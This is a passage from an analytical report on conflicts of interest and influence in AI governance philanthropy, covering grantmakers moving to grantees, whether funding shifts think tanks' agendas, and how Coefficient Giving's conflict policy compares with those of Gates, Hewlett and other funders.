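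Careful grantmakers may care more about their reputation for good judgment, which would also help them find a job. There is no public evidence that any of the moves in the table involved giving or receiving a grant as part of a bargain. But a grantmaker can be a little too generous without a bargain, and an outsider could not detect this from any single grant.

### Cooling-off rules

A cooling-off rule makes people who change jobs wait before dealing with their old employer or, in stricter versions, before starting the new job. No AI funder appears to have published such a rule for grantmakers who join grantees.

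Coefficient Giving asks staff who investigate grants to disclose prior employers that might benefit from their work, and to update the list at least once a year. Its lawyers can then recommend an independent reviewer or recusal. The public summary of the policy sets no waiting period and does not specifically mention future employers, although staff must disclose any other interest that could create a conflict. A grantmaker in serious talks with a grantee about a job should probably report the talks under that clause, but an explicit rule would be clearer.

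In *Request for Feedback*, the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller funder of AI safety work, proposed that relatively few conflicts of interest should require a fund member to withdraw completely, and that members should disclose more to compensate. The draft did require members to withdraw if they had been in a romantic relationship with an applicant within the past year.

Large funders outside AI have firmer rules about job moves. Under the Gates Foundation's *Conflict of Interest Policy*, an employee who worked for a grantee within the past six months should disclose this and stay out of managing its grant. If the job ended between six and twelve months ago, disclosure is enough. If Open Philanthropy had followed this rule, someone who left GovAI to join it in June 2025 would have stayed out of managing GovAI's grants until December. That seems a minor inconvenience, since colleagues could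 have managed those grants in the meantime.

The Gates rule covers people who join from grantees. The closest comparison for people who might leave to join a grantee is the Rotary Foundation's *Conflict of Interest Policy for Program Participants* (2018), which makes former Rotary members ineligible for its awards for 36 months. A three-year ban on working for grantees would be very harsh in AI governance because it could exclude a former grantmaker from much of the field. A lighter rule could let the person take the job but bar them for a year from asking their old colleagues for money. It could also require grantmakers to hand over a grantee's file as soon as they start discussing a job there.

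### What a connection is worth

"Revolving Door Lobbyists" (*American Economic Review*, 2012), by Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen, measures the value of professional connections in lobbying. It studies people who had worked for members of the US Congress and then become lobbyists. They earn well, but this could be because of their knowledge of legislation rather than their contacts. To separate the two, the paper examines what happened when a lobbyist's former boss left Congress, because the lobbyist then lost a connection to someone in power but still knew as much about legislation.

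The method compares changes over time. Suppose one lobbyist brings in $500,000 a year before their old senator retires and $400,000 afterwards, while similar lobbyists whose senators stay go from $500,000 to $520,000. The estimated loss is

(500,000 − 400,000) + (520,000 − 500,000) = $120,000,

because without the retirement the first lobbyist's revenue would probably have risen too. In the real data, lobbyists who had worked for a senator lost 24% of their revenue on average when the senator left, or about $182,000 a year. The fall came at once and lasted, and it was larger when the senator had been more powerful.

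A similar study of AI governance would follow grants to organisations that employ former Open Philanthropy staff and check whether funding fell when those employees' closest contacts left the funder. Nobody appears to have done this. It would be difficult because there are perhaps a few dozen such employees, and large grants arrive every two or three years, so a missing renewal might only be late. Karnofsky's departure would make a poor test because he had mostly stopped working on grants before he left.

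The 24% figure does not apply directly to AI governance. Lobbying clients pay partly for access, while a think tank may hire a former grantmaker mainly for their knowledge of AI policy. Connections could still be worth more in AI governance than in the Senate, since a lobbyist who loses one senator can approach 99 others and a think tank has had only one funder of Coefficient's size. The lobbying study measured what clients paid, so it cannot show whether any senator voted differently. Even if a think tank that employed a former grantmaker received more money, researchers would have to compare its work before and after the hire to find out whether its priorities had changed.

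## Whether closeness passes on priorities without conditions

A think tank that talks to its grantmaker every month may end up with a research agenda that its funder likes. Critics of close relationships suspect that the talking had something to do with it. Their argument has four premises:

1. Grantees learn what their grantmaker values.
2. They have reason to act on what they learn.
3. They would otherwise have chosen differently.
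4. The change does not come simply from the grantmaker persuading them with good reasons.

If all four are true of a grantee, the funder's priorities have passed to it without a formal condition. If only the fourth is false, the priorities have still passed, but as ideas usually do between colleagues, and few people would object to that. The argument may hold for one grantee but not another, even when the same foundation funds both, so it is more useful to ask how often it holds than whether it does.

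### What grantees learn

Coefficient's grantees can learn its preferences from its published priorities, its grantmakers' questions and regular check-ins. A grantmaker who also advises them or sits on their board will usually tell them more.

The best evidence about what grantees hear from funders comes from American schools policy. *What Gates and Broad Could Have Learned From Ford* (Tompkins-Stange, 2016) draws on 60 interviews for a book, *Policy Patrons*, about four foundations that tried to change how states run their schools. Gates and Broad were "outcome-oriented", meaning they settled on policies, such as common standards and merit pay for teachers, and looked for people to bring them about. Ford and Kellogg were "field-oriented", meaning they supported organisations with less direction and without such a specific goal.

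A grantee of an outcome-oriented foundation almost certainly knows what the funder wants. In *Policy Patrons*, a recorded talk at the University of Michigan's Ford School, Tompkins-Stange quoted an interviewee from the outcome-oriented side: "We treat our grantees as contractors." Someone at the Ford Foundation, by contrast, refused to do what most foundations do, "which is come up with the answer and sell it".

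Coefficient has features of both approaches. It gives a good deal of general support, as Ford and Kellogg tend to do, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review's review of *Policy Patrons*. But its grantmakers also design projects and recruit founders for them. Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, seems to recognise that this could lead to treating grantees almost like subcontractors, which he has warned about.

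The interviews have limits. Morey (2016), in *Maribel Morey Reviews Tompkins-Stange’s POLICY PATRONS (2016)*, pointed out that Tompkins-Stange had to promise her sources anonymity, whereas archival historians must cite documents that others can check. Many of the interviewees worked for foundations, so the book covers funders' intentions better than grantees' responses. Tompkins-Stange also said she studied these four foundations because she could get access to them, and more secretive funders may behave differently.

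Grantees can also misread their funders. If a director mistakes a grantmaker's doubts about chip exports for enthusiasm and starts a project on the subject, the funder has changed the think tank's plans but hasn't passed on a priority. Closeness probably makes such mistakes rarer, since a grantmaker on the board would hear about the project and could correct the director. This premise is therefore easy to accept for close relationships but weaker for a grantee that hears from its funder twice a year.

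### Reasons to go along

Money is the obvious reason to act on a funder's preferences, and Coefficient has supplied most of what the large AI safety funders give. Tompkins-Stange said that a grant from a very large foundation also brings prestige, social connections and political capital. She doubted that any school system short of cash would turn down funding from Gates. A young think tank in Washington may be in a similar position, particularly if its grantmaker can introduce it to other donors.

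Some funders have made the incentive explicit. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) recounts how Peabody Coal gave regularly to the St Louis branch of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, until the branch criticised coal in comments to the Environmental Protection Agency. When the branch's president asked why the gifts had stopped, the company replied, "We only give money to our friends". Nobody appears to have reported an AI governance funder saying anything like this to a grantee.

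Grantees also have reasons to resist a funder's priorities. A think tank is useful to a funder partly because officials trust it, and they would trust it less if they caught it repeating a donor's opinions. A sensible grantmaker knows this and may prefer a grantee who disagrees. Grantees may also be able to get money elsewhere. *A genealogy of AI safety*, an analysis of the field's grants and publications, found that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023, as public bodies in Britain, Canada, Australia and elsewhere began paying for safety work. But much of that money probably goes to technical research, and a group that lobbies a government can't easily depend on the same government for grants.

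The incentive to follow a grantmaker's hints varies so much between grantees that averages may mislead. A tenured professor at Georgetown can ignore the hints with little personal risk, but the head of a two-year-old nonprofit with one donor has to consider how ignoring them might affect six employees' salaries.

### What grantees would have done anyway

The third premise is the hardest to establish because nobody can observe what a think tank would have studied without its grant. The main alternative explanation is selection, through which a funder can end up surrounded by people who already agreed with it.

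Suppose that 100 think tanks send proposals to a funder that cares most about accident reporting, and 30 of the proposals match this priority. The funder supports 20 think tanks, 18 of which had matching proposals. An outsider who saw only the results would find that 90% of the funded groups work on accident reporting, compared with 15% of the unfunded groups (12 of 80). No think tank changed its plans, so the gap comes entirely from the funder's choice of which groups to support.

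Following the groups over time is more informative. In another set of think tanks, suppose that the share of work matching the funder's priorities rises from 50% to 90% among those that receive grants, and from 30% to 40% among those that don't. The funded groups' extra rise is

(90 − 50) − (40 − 30) = 30 percentage points.

As in the study of lobbyists' revenue, subtracting the comparison group's rise removes changes that would probably have happened anyway. The remaining 30 points suggest influence, but selection could also explain them, because a good grantmaker looks for organisations that are already moving in a promising direction. If the funded groups had gone from 20% to 50% in the three years before their grants, while the unfunded groups stayed at 30%, they were already gaining 30 points on the others before any money arrived, and their later gain continued that trend.

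Growth can produce the same figures. A think tank that publishes ten studies a year, five of them on accidents, has a matching share of 50%. If a grant pays for 40 more studies a year, all on accidents, the share rises to 45 out of 50, or 90%, even though the original staff's work hasn't changed. Few organisations grow that fast, but even ten extra studies on accidents would raise the share to 75%. The money has changed what the think tank publishes, but its relationship with the grantmaker may have played no part in the change.

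To isolate the effect of closeness, researchers would have to compare grantees that received similar sums but had different relationships with the funder, such as groups that applied through an open call and groups whose grantmaker advises them every month. This comparison would still be imperfect, because grantmakers probably spend more time with people they already agree with. A funder could avoid this problem by assigning grantees to grantmakers at random and later checking whether each grantee's agenda had moved towards its grantmaker's interests. No AI funder appears to have tried this.

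### Shared training and common events

Grantmakers and grantees may also agree because they learned the same things in the same places. At Princeton CITP, a centre for research on technology policy, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues studied the culture of people who work on AI safety. They argued that the community's online forums, career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research and prize competitions reinforce one another and help spread its ideas through companies, universities and policy organisations.

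Two students might join the same reading group, follow the same forums and take the same career advice. If one later becomes a grantmaker and the other runs a think tank, they will agree about a great deal before they ever discuss a grant. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem, and perhaps gave up some of academia's strengths in doing so. People in such a setting may hear fewer outside objections, so their agreement can last longer than the evidence justifies.

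Ahmed and colleagues described how beliefs form and spread, but they did not measure how much any grantee's beliefs changed after a grant. Shared training also can't be fully separated from funder influence as an explanation for shared views, because funders paid for some of the training. Campos and Schiff list conferences, fellowships, internships and support for young researchers among what Open Philanthropy's money made possible. A think tank director who arrived with the funder's views may have picked them up years earlier, on a course the same funder supported.

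The collapse of the FTX Future Fund in November 2022 is a rough test of how far these beliefs depend on money. The fund had committed large sums to this community in under a year, and the community kept growing after that money was gone, so its members evidently did not hold their beliefs just to please that donor. But Open Philanthropy was still funding many of them, so the episode cannot show what would happen if the largest funder left.

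Outside events can also move funders and grantees in the same direction. According to Campos and Schiff, after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the AI safety community shifted much of its attention from technical research to policy, and Open Philanthropy rapidly increased its grants for policy work. A technical group that took up policy in 2023 would have moved in the same direction as its funder at nearly the same time. It might have done so to please the funder, but it might also have been responding to ChatGPT and to the sudden willingness of congressional staff to return calls about AI.

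### Influence from grantees on funders

Priorities can also pass from grantees to funders. While Open Philanthropy was considering its 2017 grant to OpenAI, two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy, as it disclosed on its page about the grant. If OpenAI and its funder agreed about safety research in the following years, the funder may have got its opinions from OpenAI's staff.

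Campos and Schiff name Amodei, Christiano and Karnofsky as the three people who embodied a new outlook in the field from about 2015. Compared with the earlier generation at MIRI, people with this outlook thought that making AI safe was less hopeless and that AI would improve gradually enough to leave time to learn from experiments. They also favoured working closely with the leading companies. It is unclear who persuaded whom, and because the three talked so often, there may be no single answer.

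MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had developed many of the field's basic concepts before Open Philanthropy had an AI programme. Open Philanthropy later funded both, and Muehlhauser worked at MIRI before joining it. Some of what a new think tank learns from Coefficient today may therefore have started with an older grantee.

In 2023 Open Philanthropy also offered $225,000 in prizes for essays that might change its thinking about AI risk. That is a good sign of openness, although a funder that asks for arguments still decides which ones to believe, and it has far more money than the essayist to act on them.

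### Corporate gifts and public comments

The closest thing to a measurement of influence without conditions is a study of American companies and the charities they support. US agencies must publish most proposed rules, accept public comments and consider them before making a final decision. Bertrand and colleagues collected comments from 2003 to 2016 and matched them with tax records of grants by large companies' foundations. Their sample included about 11,000 nonprofits that had received a corporate grant and commented on at least one rule. They asked whether a nonprofit became more likely to comment on the same rules as a company soon after the company gave it money.

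In a typical year, the chance that a particular company and a particular nonprofit would comment on the same rule was only 0.175%. A gift in that year or the year before went with an increase of 0.133 percentage points, which in relative terms is

0.133 ÷ 0.175 = 76%.

This calculation compares each pair with itself in other years, so it allows for the interests that a drug company and a health charity always share. When Bertrand and colleagues also allowed for years in which a company or nonprofit was unusually active, the increase was 46%. In that stricter version, gifts made just after the comments showed no such link. This timing makes it less likely that the two organisations were growing closer for some other reason.

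The wording of the comments also became more alike after a gift, by about 6% of a standard deviation. If the similarity scores follow a bell curve, a pair of comments of average similarity would move from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The evidence for this small shift only just passed a lenient statistical test. Bertrand and colleagues also scored how negative each comment was, and found no sign that a gift brought the two comments' scores closer together. The evidence that gifts affect which rules a nonprofit comments on is thus much stronger than the evidence that they affect its opinion.

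Bertrand and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that some nonprofits adjust their comments in return for support. The second is that companies find nonprofits that already agree with them about a coming rule and fund them so that they can afford to comment. Bertrand and colleagues doubt that the second explanation covers everything, because a company would have to time its gifts very precisely.

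That doubt is weaker in AI governance, where grantmakers deliberately look for people whose work suits the moment. A funder that expects a law on accident reporting next year will look for experts on accident reporting now. If a study like this one found that AI governance grantees took up a subject soon after their grants arrived, the reason might only be that the grantmakers had chosen well.

Research and policy groups, which most resemble AI governance grantees, commented more often than the average nonprofit, but gifts seemed to affect them less. That second difference was marginally significant at best, so think tanks can take only slight reassurance from it.

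Bertrand and colleagues supplemented the statistics with individual cases, and in some of them the donor clearly benefited. The Coca-Cola Foundation gave an unconditional $1 million to a national association of children's dentists. The association had called soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay, but around the time of the gift it began to describe the evidence as "unclear".

Another case, Coca-Cola's $1.5 million gift to the Global Energy Balance Network, looks more like hands-on grantmaking. The network was an anti-obesity group that emphasised lack of exercise. Coca-Cola's chief health and science officer suggested material for its website, helped to choose its leaders and edited its mission statement. A grantmaker who advises an AI think tank may do some of the same things. The important difference is that Coca-Cola sold a product whose reputation the group could protect,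 while most foundations have nothing to sell. This difference is smaller for donors with large holdings in AI companies.

The oil company Mobil left a rare written record of what it had achieved through a board seat. It funded the National Safety Council and had an employee on the council's board. In a budget document for its 1994 grants, Mobil's foundation listed among the benefits that the company had got the board to pass a resolution in 1989. The resolution opposed any requirement to use alternative fuels until studies had shown that they reduced the risk of death, illness or injury. Staff who must justify a budget have a motive to exaggerate their success. There is no comparable public record of Karnofsky's years on OpenAI's board.

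These cases became public through lawsuits, leaks and journalists, so they are probably among the worst. They show that a gift without conditions can change what a grantee says, but not how often this happens among foundations with charitable aims.

### Persuasion by good reasons

A grantmaker may change a grantee's plans by giving good advice. Suppose the think tank studying AI accidents wants to campaign for a reporting law in one state, and its grantmaker argues that Congress is about to override state laws on the subject. The director checks, agrees, and moves two researchers to federal work. The change came from a relationship with the funder, but the director would have been foolish to ignore the argument.

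If a director accepts a grantmaker's argument but would have ignored it from someone who knows as much and has no say over funding, such as a recently retired grantmaker, perhaps the money helped persuade them. An intern would be a worse comparison, because a director might reasonably listen more carefully to a person who talks to dozens of organisations, whether or not that person controls any grants. Karnofsky's wish to get away from the "power dynamics" of philanthropy suggests that he suspected people of treating his arguments differently because of his job.

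Directors may not know why they changed their minds. A director who wants a funder's argument to be true, because agreeing will make next year easier, may sincerely find it convincing. Directors also spend more time on a funder's arguments than on other people's. They will take a call from the grantmaker but may never open an email from a critic with a better case.

Education research offers some indirect evidence. *How the Political Economy of Knowledge Production Shapes Education Policy* (Reckhow, Tompkins-Stange and Galey-Horn, 2021) analysed congressional testimony about teacher quality from 2003 to 2015, along with 60 interviews. Witnesses from groups with philanthropic grants were more likely to support new ways of evaluating teachers. Mentioning particular research made no difference to this.

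If research had convinced the grantees, one might expect the witnesses who cited it to be the keenest supporters. The absence of such a link is a reason to doubt that they were persuaded mainly by evidence. But witnesses with a few minutes to speak may leave out the studies that convinced them, and the foundations may have funded groups that already supported the policies. In earlier work on the same subject, Reckhow and Tompkins-Stange looked for reports that two or more witnesses had cited, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Reforming the Education Debate*. Shared citations can show that people draw on the same research, but not whether a funder introduced them to it.

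Later events in education showed that funders can win over their allies without convincing everyone else. The Gates and Broad foundations worked mainly with governors, senior officials and national reform groups, and by 2012 they had achieved several of their goals, including common standards across much of the country. Then teachers, parents and students rebelled. In some states more than a fifth of students refused to take the required tests, and in December 2015 President Obama signed a law that returned much authority over schools to the states. Tompkins-Stange thought the foundations had failed to make their case to ordinary parents and teachers. The Gates Foundation's chief executive later admitted it had missed an early chance to involve them.

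This history suggests that a funder can mistake agreement among its grantees for wider support. An AI governance funder could do this if it heard the same opinion from ten think tanks it had chosen itself. There is little evidence here about whether the grantees in this history believed what they were saying, since the opposition came mostly from other people.

### Evidence from AI governance

Very little of the evidence from AI itself is quantitative. Campos and Schiff wrote that the growth in funding had allowed Open Philanthropy "to express its strategic preferences and ideology through numerous channels". They based this on a history of the whole field, and did not compare any grantee's work before and after a grant. The same history describes a community with strong shared beliefs long before Open Philanthropy arrived, so it supports the idea that Open Philanthropy chose grantees who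 already shared its priorities at least as well as the idea that it influenced them.

*A genealogy of AI safety* found that funding for governance ran ahead of publications. That could mean researchers followed funders, but money would usually come first even if researchers had chosen every topic, because a new think tank has to pay salaries before it can publish. In interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, scientific attention was by contrast about 37 times what the field's roughly $1 million in grants would predict. A subject can evidently flourish without much philanthropy, at least when companies have their own reasons to study it.

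These figures describe whole subjects, not the choices of particular organisations. No published study appears to have compared the agendas of AI governance grantees before and after their grants with those of similar groups that received no grants. Such a study would be possible because think tanks publish their reports and many comment on proposed rules. Researchers could use the method of *Hall of Mirrors* to measure how closely each comment resembles the priorities that Open Philanthropy published in 2020 and 2024. They would still need to find out which grantees were closest to their grantmakers.

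### The critics and the replies

Critics of Open Philanthropy made some of their best-known arguments in the autumn of 2023, in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, thought the funder's network was fixated on speculative harms. Raji worried that lawmakers would neglect the harms AI was already causing, such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy, and would adopt "fundamentally inappropriate" policies. Raji also feared that experts funded by Open Philanthropy would push for AI developers to need government licences, which only a few companies could obtain.

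Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, described the focus on cataclysmic risk as "speculative science fiction". He said Open Philanthropy's network followed the same playbook as one Eric Schmidt had built, placing people in various positions with suitable funding. He also thought Congress might address AI only once before losing interest, so a debate about distant risks could use up that opportunity.

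Most of this criticism does not depend on the four premises. If a funder gives $50 million to a think tank focused on catastrophes and nothing to one focused on bias, officials will hear more about catastrophes, even if nobody at either think tank has changed their mind. Neither Raji nor Venkatasubramanian pointed to a grantee that had changed its position after receiving money, and their main complaint would still apply if no grantee ever had.

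The grantees mostly responded to the charge that money had changed their conclusions. CSET and RAND said that funders did not control their research, but even if that is completely true, it does not answer Venkatasubramanian's complaint about who gets heard. Hiday, RAND's spokesperson, did address that complaint when he said that analysts can and should discuss catastrophic risks alongside other effects of AI. He and Venkatasubramanian disagreed about how much attention Congress can spare, which neither had measured.

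Alexa Whaley, a spokesperson for CNAS, replied that the think tank takes no institutional positions and accepts money from a broad range of sources. Having no institutional positions leaves its researchers free to disagree with a donor and with one another. It also means that CNAS itself will never publicly oppose a policy its funder likes, so outsiders can learn little about its independence from its silence.

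Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, replied to critics that its AI policy grantees included "many who don't particularly share our concerns around catastrophic risks". He did not name them or say how much of the money they received. If he is right, Open Philanthropy selected grantees for shared concerns less strictly than the critics supposed.

Those grantees would also be the best place to look for influence. Another report on catastrophic AI risks from a group that had always worried about them would not be evidence of influence. But if a group had no interest in these risks before its grant and wrote about them more each year afterwards, selection for shared beliefs would be a poor explanation. Researchers would still have to rule out honest persuasion and events such as the release of ChatGPT.

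### Grantees who disagree in public

Some grantees have criticised their funder openly, which few would do if they were afraid of it. When Open Philanthropy first funded MIRI, it wrote that it had strong reservations about the group's research. In 2023 MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, argued that governments should stop the development of advanced AI until researchers knew how to make it safe. Campos and Schiff contrast this with Karnofsky's hope that AI models might eventually do much of the safety research, a plan that Yudkowsky's side of the debate expected to fail or backfire.

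MIRI is a good example of a grantee that kept its own views, but this was easier for MIRI because it had held them long before the grants and received large cryptocurrency donations from other people in 2021. It also worked mainly on technical research at the time of the grants, so it is weaker evidence about a governance think tank that depends on one funder.

Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the LessWrong forum, is another case. Its head, Oliver Habryka, criticised Open Philanthropy in public for years, including while it was funding Lightcone. By late 2024 Lightcone had lost that support and was asking the public for donations. Good Ventures had withdrawn from several areas around then, so the criticism may have had nothing to do with it. Another grantee would have found it hard to tell whether it had, and might have kept quiet just in case.

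Examples of disagreement with a funder are harder to find among grantees that work mainly on AI governance. Matheny and Scharre disagreed with an Anthropic co-founder about licences, but not with their funder, whose spokesperson had defended rules for the most advanced models.

The shortage of public dissent is ambiguous. Some think tanks may agree with Coefficient, others may fear it, and many directors may prefer to raise objections privately, where a grantmaker is more likely to listen. A confidential survey could distinguish these explanations by asking directors whether they had ever dropped a project, softened a conclusion or withheld a criticism because of what they thought a funder wanted. It should also ask when they had refused a grantmaker who urged them to change course, because outsiders hardly ever hear about those cases.

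## Conflicts of interest in deciding grants

A close relationship can influence a grantmaker's decisions as well as a grantee's work. When a think tank studying AI accidents applies for a renewal, its grantmaker may have spoken regularly with its director for two years, suggested its second hire and told colleagues that the project was going well. A grantmaker with no ties to the think tank would find it easier to reject the application, but would know much less about the quality of its work.

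### Financial, personal and role conflicts

In a financial conflict, the decision could make the grantmaker or their household richer or poorer. A grantmaker who owned shares in an AI company would have this conflict when deciding whether to fund research on making such companies pay for accidents. In a personal conflict, the grantmaker cares about somebody who stands to gain or lose, such as a sibling, a former partner or a close friend. A role conflict comes from a second position with duties of its own. Ajeya Cotra had one when she led Open Philanthropy's technical safety grantmaking and sat on the board of Redwood Research, a grantee. Her duties to the two organisations could conflict even if she gained nothing from Redwood's success.

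One relationship can create several kinds of conflict. Holden Karnofsky's marriage to Anthropic's president, for example, gave him both a personal and a financial reason to care how the company did. Each kind of conflict has a different remedy. Selling shares ends most financial conflicts, and resigning from a board ends the formal part of a role conflict. People can't end a friendship on demand, so about all a funder can do is have someone else make the decision.

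### Loyalty to a strategy

Grantmakers who write strategy have another reason to favour some grantees. Suppose a grantmaker wrote a memo arguing that funders were neglecting accident reporting, persuaded colleagues to set aside $5 million for it, and recruited someone to found a think tank on the subject. Three years later, the think tank's reports are competent, but no government office uses them. Recommending against renewal would mean admitting that the memo was partly wrong. The grantmaker would have this reason to favour renewal even with no relevant shares, no friends at the think tank and no seat on its board.

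Coefficient Giving defines a conflict of interest as an actual or perceived conflict between a person's "private interests" and their official responsibilities. Attachment to a strategy doesn't fit this definition well, because writing the memo was part of the job and a funder presumably wants its staff to believe in what they fund. If belief in a strategy disqualified a grantmaker, Coefficient would have to put its AI governance budget in the hands of people who doubted that AI governance was worth funding.

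However, a grantmaker's reputation is a private interest, because someone whose big idea succeeds may get a promotion, a larger budget or a better job elsewhere. Coefficient asks its investigators to disclose specific ties to people and organisations, namely family, romantic partners, close friends, providers of financial support, prior employers, and mentors or mentees. It also asks about any other interest that could create a conflict. A cautious person might take that to include a reputation, but a grantmaker could fill in the form honestly without mentioning the memo.

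The definition therefore probably covers the career benefit but not the sincere conviction, even though both lead to the same recommendation and the grantmaker may not be able to tell them apart. Recusal would not help much anyway, because the colleague who took over would probably work under the same strategy. It would be more useful to write down, at the first grant, what would count as failure, and to ask someone from another team to judge the renewal against it.

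### Coefficient's policy step by step

Coefficient's conflict policy applies to all its staff, with extra duties for anyone who investigates or recommends grants. A new member of the governance team would start by listing relationships and financial interests that might matter, and would disclose any that overlapped with the team's grants. The list would include, for example, a think tank director who was a former housemate and still a close friend.

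Coefficient encourages investigators to add new conflicts as they arise between the required yearly updates, but the timing is partly up to them. A friendship that begins in February could in principle stay off the list until the following January, after a grant renewal. This is less likely because a separate rule requires staff to generally report a potential conflict as soon as they can reasonably foresee it.

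The legal team then reviews the list with Coefficient's leadership and, where appropriate, the investigator. It can recommend telling the grant's other approvers about the conflict, bringing in an independent reviewer, or taking the investigator off the case. The choice depends on how serious the conflict is, how likely it is to cause bias or look unfair, and whether a reasonable alternative reviewer is available.

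That last factor is reasonable to consider, but it has an odd effect in a small field. A friendship that would lead to recusal on a team of twelve might lead only to disclosure on a team of two, even though the friendship is just as strong and fewer colleagues could notice a mistake. Because so few people approve each grant, catching a mistake depends heavily on how closely they read the file.

At the start of every investigation or renewal, the investigator must make sure that their manager and any other approvers know about the conflict and the steps required. Coefficient promises never to hold over-disclosure against anyone, and may treat a failure to disclose as a performance issue. These incentives encourage disclosure, but the system still relies on people to report their own conflicts. The disclosures are also internal. Open Philanthropy largely stopped publishing such statements alongside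 its grants in 2017, so a rejected applicant cannot check who recused themselves.

The rules on financial conflicts are firmer. Staff may not trade in companies on a restricted list or trade on important non-public information, and they must disclose any gift worth more than $50 that they cannot politely refuse. Most organisations have more precise rules about gifts than about friendships, probably because rules about gifts are much easier to write.

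Coefficient generally discourages staff from joining nonprofit boards, especially those of grantees and potential grantees, because a director's duties can conflict with a grantmaker's job. It allows board service under certain conditions, which it does not list publicly. It encourages staff to consider becoming board observers or giving the organisation detailed feedback instead.

A grantmaker who observes a think tank's board meetings or gives it detailed feedback, instead of joining the board, avoids a director's legal duty but can still become attached to the organisation. An observer who has sat through many difficult meetings with the staff will probably want them to succeed. A grantmaker whose feedback led to the current plan will later have to judge that plan. Feedback is still the better choice for most grants, because the grantmaker can criticise the think tank freely to colleagues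 without breaking a director's obligations.

The policy on Open Philanthropy's website in 2025 was similar but gave more examples. It separated one-off situations, such as a grantee paying for a staff member to attend an event, from continuing relationships, such as a staff member's spouse being an executive at a grantee. Another example was investigating a grant to a friend or romantic partner. Coefficient dropped these examples from the public summary, which makes it harder for outsiders to tell which conflicts the funder considers serious.

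The older summary also said that the legal team kept a list of "material conflicts" that required investigators to take certain steps. In the current summary, the legal team "recommends" measures, which can still include a requirement to step aside. This may only be a change in wording. The older public summary had no section on boards, but the internal policy may have had one, so it is unclear when Coefficient began to discourage board service.

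### How other funders draw the line

The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, a large Californian foundation that funds work well beyond AI, bases its definition of a conflict on people's roles. Under its policy, last revised in March 2020, a conflict exists when someone can influence a grant and has an "affiliation" with the organisation that would benefit. Affiliations include serving on the organisation's board, working for it or consulting for it, whether or not the person gains anything. Hewlett therefore does not have to decide whether an unpaid board seat is a private interest.

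Hewlett's usual response is also stricter. A person with an affiliation should abstain, and should give information only if the people deciding ask for it. Staff may introduce the foundation to an organisation they are affiliated with, but must then leave any meeting that discusses it. The foundation records the abstention in writing, which has the advantage that somebody could later check the file to see who took part.

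But the ban on using personal influence does not apply to employees whose seats on grantees' boards the foundation has approved. An employee needs the president's permission before serving on a grantee's board, and Hewlett grants it only if the service would not compromise the foundation. The employee may then recommend a grant to that organisation, provided that they disclose the relationship again beforehand and that the disclosure is reported to Hewlett's own board and recorded in its minutes. Separate guidelines on staff board service may add further limits.

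Hewlett tells staff to review their close relationships, but its definition of an affiliation names only spouses, partners, ancestors and descendants, not friends. Coefficient asks directly about close friends and mentors, who matter more in a field where many people met through the same fellowships. Neither policy clearly covers a grantmaker's loyalty to a strategy. A grantmaker who recruited a think tank's founder is closely involved with it, but Hewlett probably did not intend its rule to cover involvement that is an ordinary part of the job.

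The Gates Foundation's fixed periods for former employers can be arbitrary, since friendships can outlast them, but they mean a legal team doesn't have to judge how close someone still is to former colleagues.

The Long-Term Future Fund, part of EA Funds, works differently from all three foundations. A small group of fund members decides its grants, and many of them have had other jobs in the same field. Its draft policy relies mainly on disclosure, which is sensible because if every member who knew an applicant had to withdraw from the decision, sometimes nobody who understood the application might be left.

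In *COI policies for grantmakers*, Wise (2023) suggests that a grantmaker who is close to an applicant could share information and opinions but take no part in the final vote or recommendation. Grantmakers who are friends or housemates of an applicant would have to disclose the tie but not withdraw. Wise also quotes a grantmaking programme that let people propose grants to friends, co-workers and themselves, with extra screening, and treated grants to romantic partners as the main exception. That rule is very loose, although proposing a grant gives a person less power than approving one.

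Wise suggests that when a grantmaker has a tie serious enough for recusal, the programme should tell the applicant that someone else will decide on any future application. The applicant then has no reason to start or continue a relationship with the grantmaker to get funding. This policy would suit larger funders too.

### The informed friend and the neutral stranger

Recusal often excludes the person who knows the most. Suppose a funder must repeatedly choose between two proposals, one of them from a grantmaker's friend. The friend's proposal is better half the time. A reviewer who knows neither applicant picks the better proposal 70% of the time.

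The close reviewer always backs the friend's proposal when it is better. When it is worse, the close reviewer wrongly backs it 40% of the time and otherwise chooses correctly. The close reviewer's overall accuracy is

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.8,

or 80%. In this case recusal would make the funder's choices worse. If the error rate rose from 40% to 60%, accuracy would fall to

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.7,

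and the close reviewer would have no advantage left.

The answer also depends on how good the friend's proposals are. If they are better only 20% of the time, a close reviewer with the original 40% error rate is right in

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.68,

or 68% of cases, slightly less often than the stranger. A grantmaker with talented friends can afford more bias than one with mediocre friends, but it would be awkward to put this in a written policy.

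The close reviewer gives the funder better results overall but treats the friend's rival worse than the distant reviewer does. The distant reviewer's errors presumably fall on both applicants equally, so a rival with the better proposal loses 30% of the time. With the close reviewer, that rival loses 40% of the time, and the friend never loses with the better proposal. If the rival notices and stops applying, the funder will eventually lose some of the better results.

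A funder can sometimes keep a close reviewer's knowledge while reducing their bias. Suppose the reviewer has to explain the recommendation to a colleague, who catches half of the wrong endorsements and overturns no correct decisions. The error rate falls to 20%, and accuracy rises to 90%. This is the basic argument for adding an independent reviewer instead of requiring full recusal. The gain would be smaller in practice, because real colleagues will also overturn some correct decisions.

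### Evidence from medical research

*Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017), the best-known attempt to measure this trade-off, studied the committees of scientists who score grant applications at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). It found that reviewers were both better informed and more biased about work close to their own. Their knowledge improved funding decisions slightly more than their bias worsened them.

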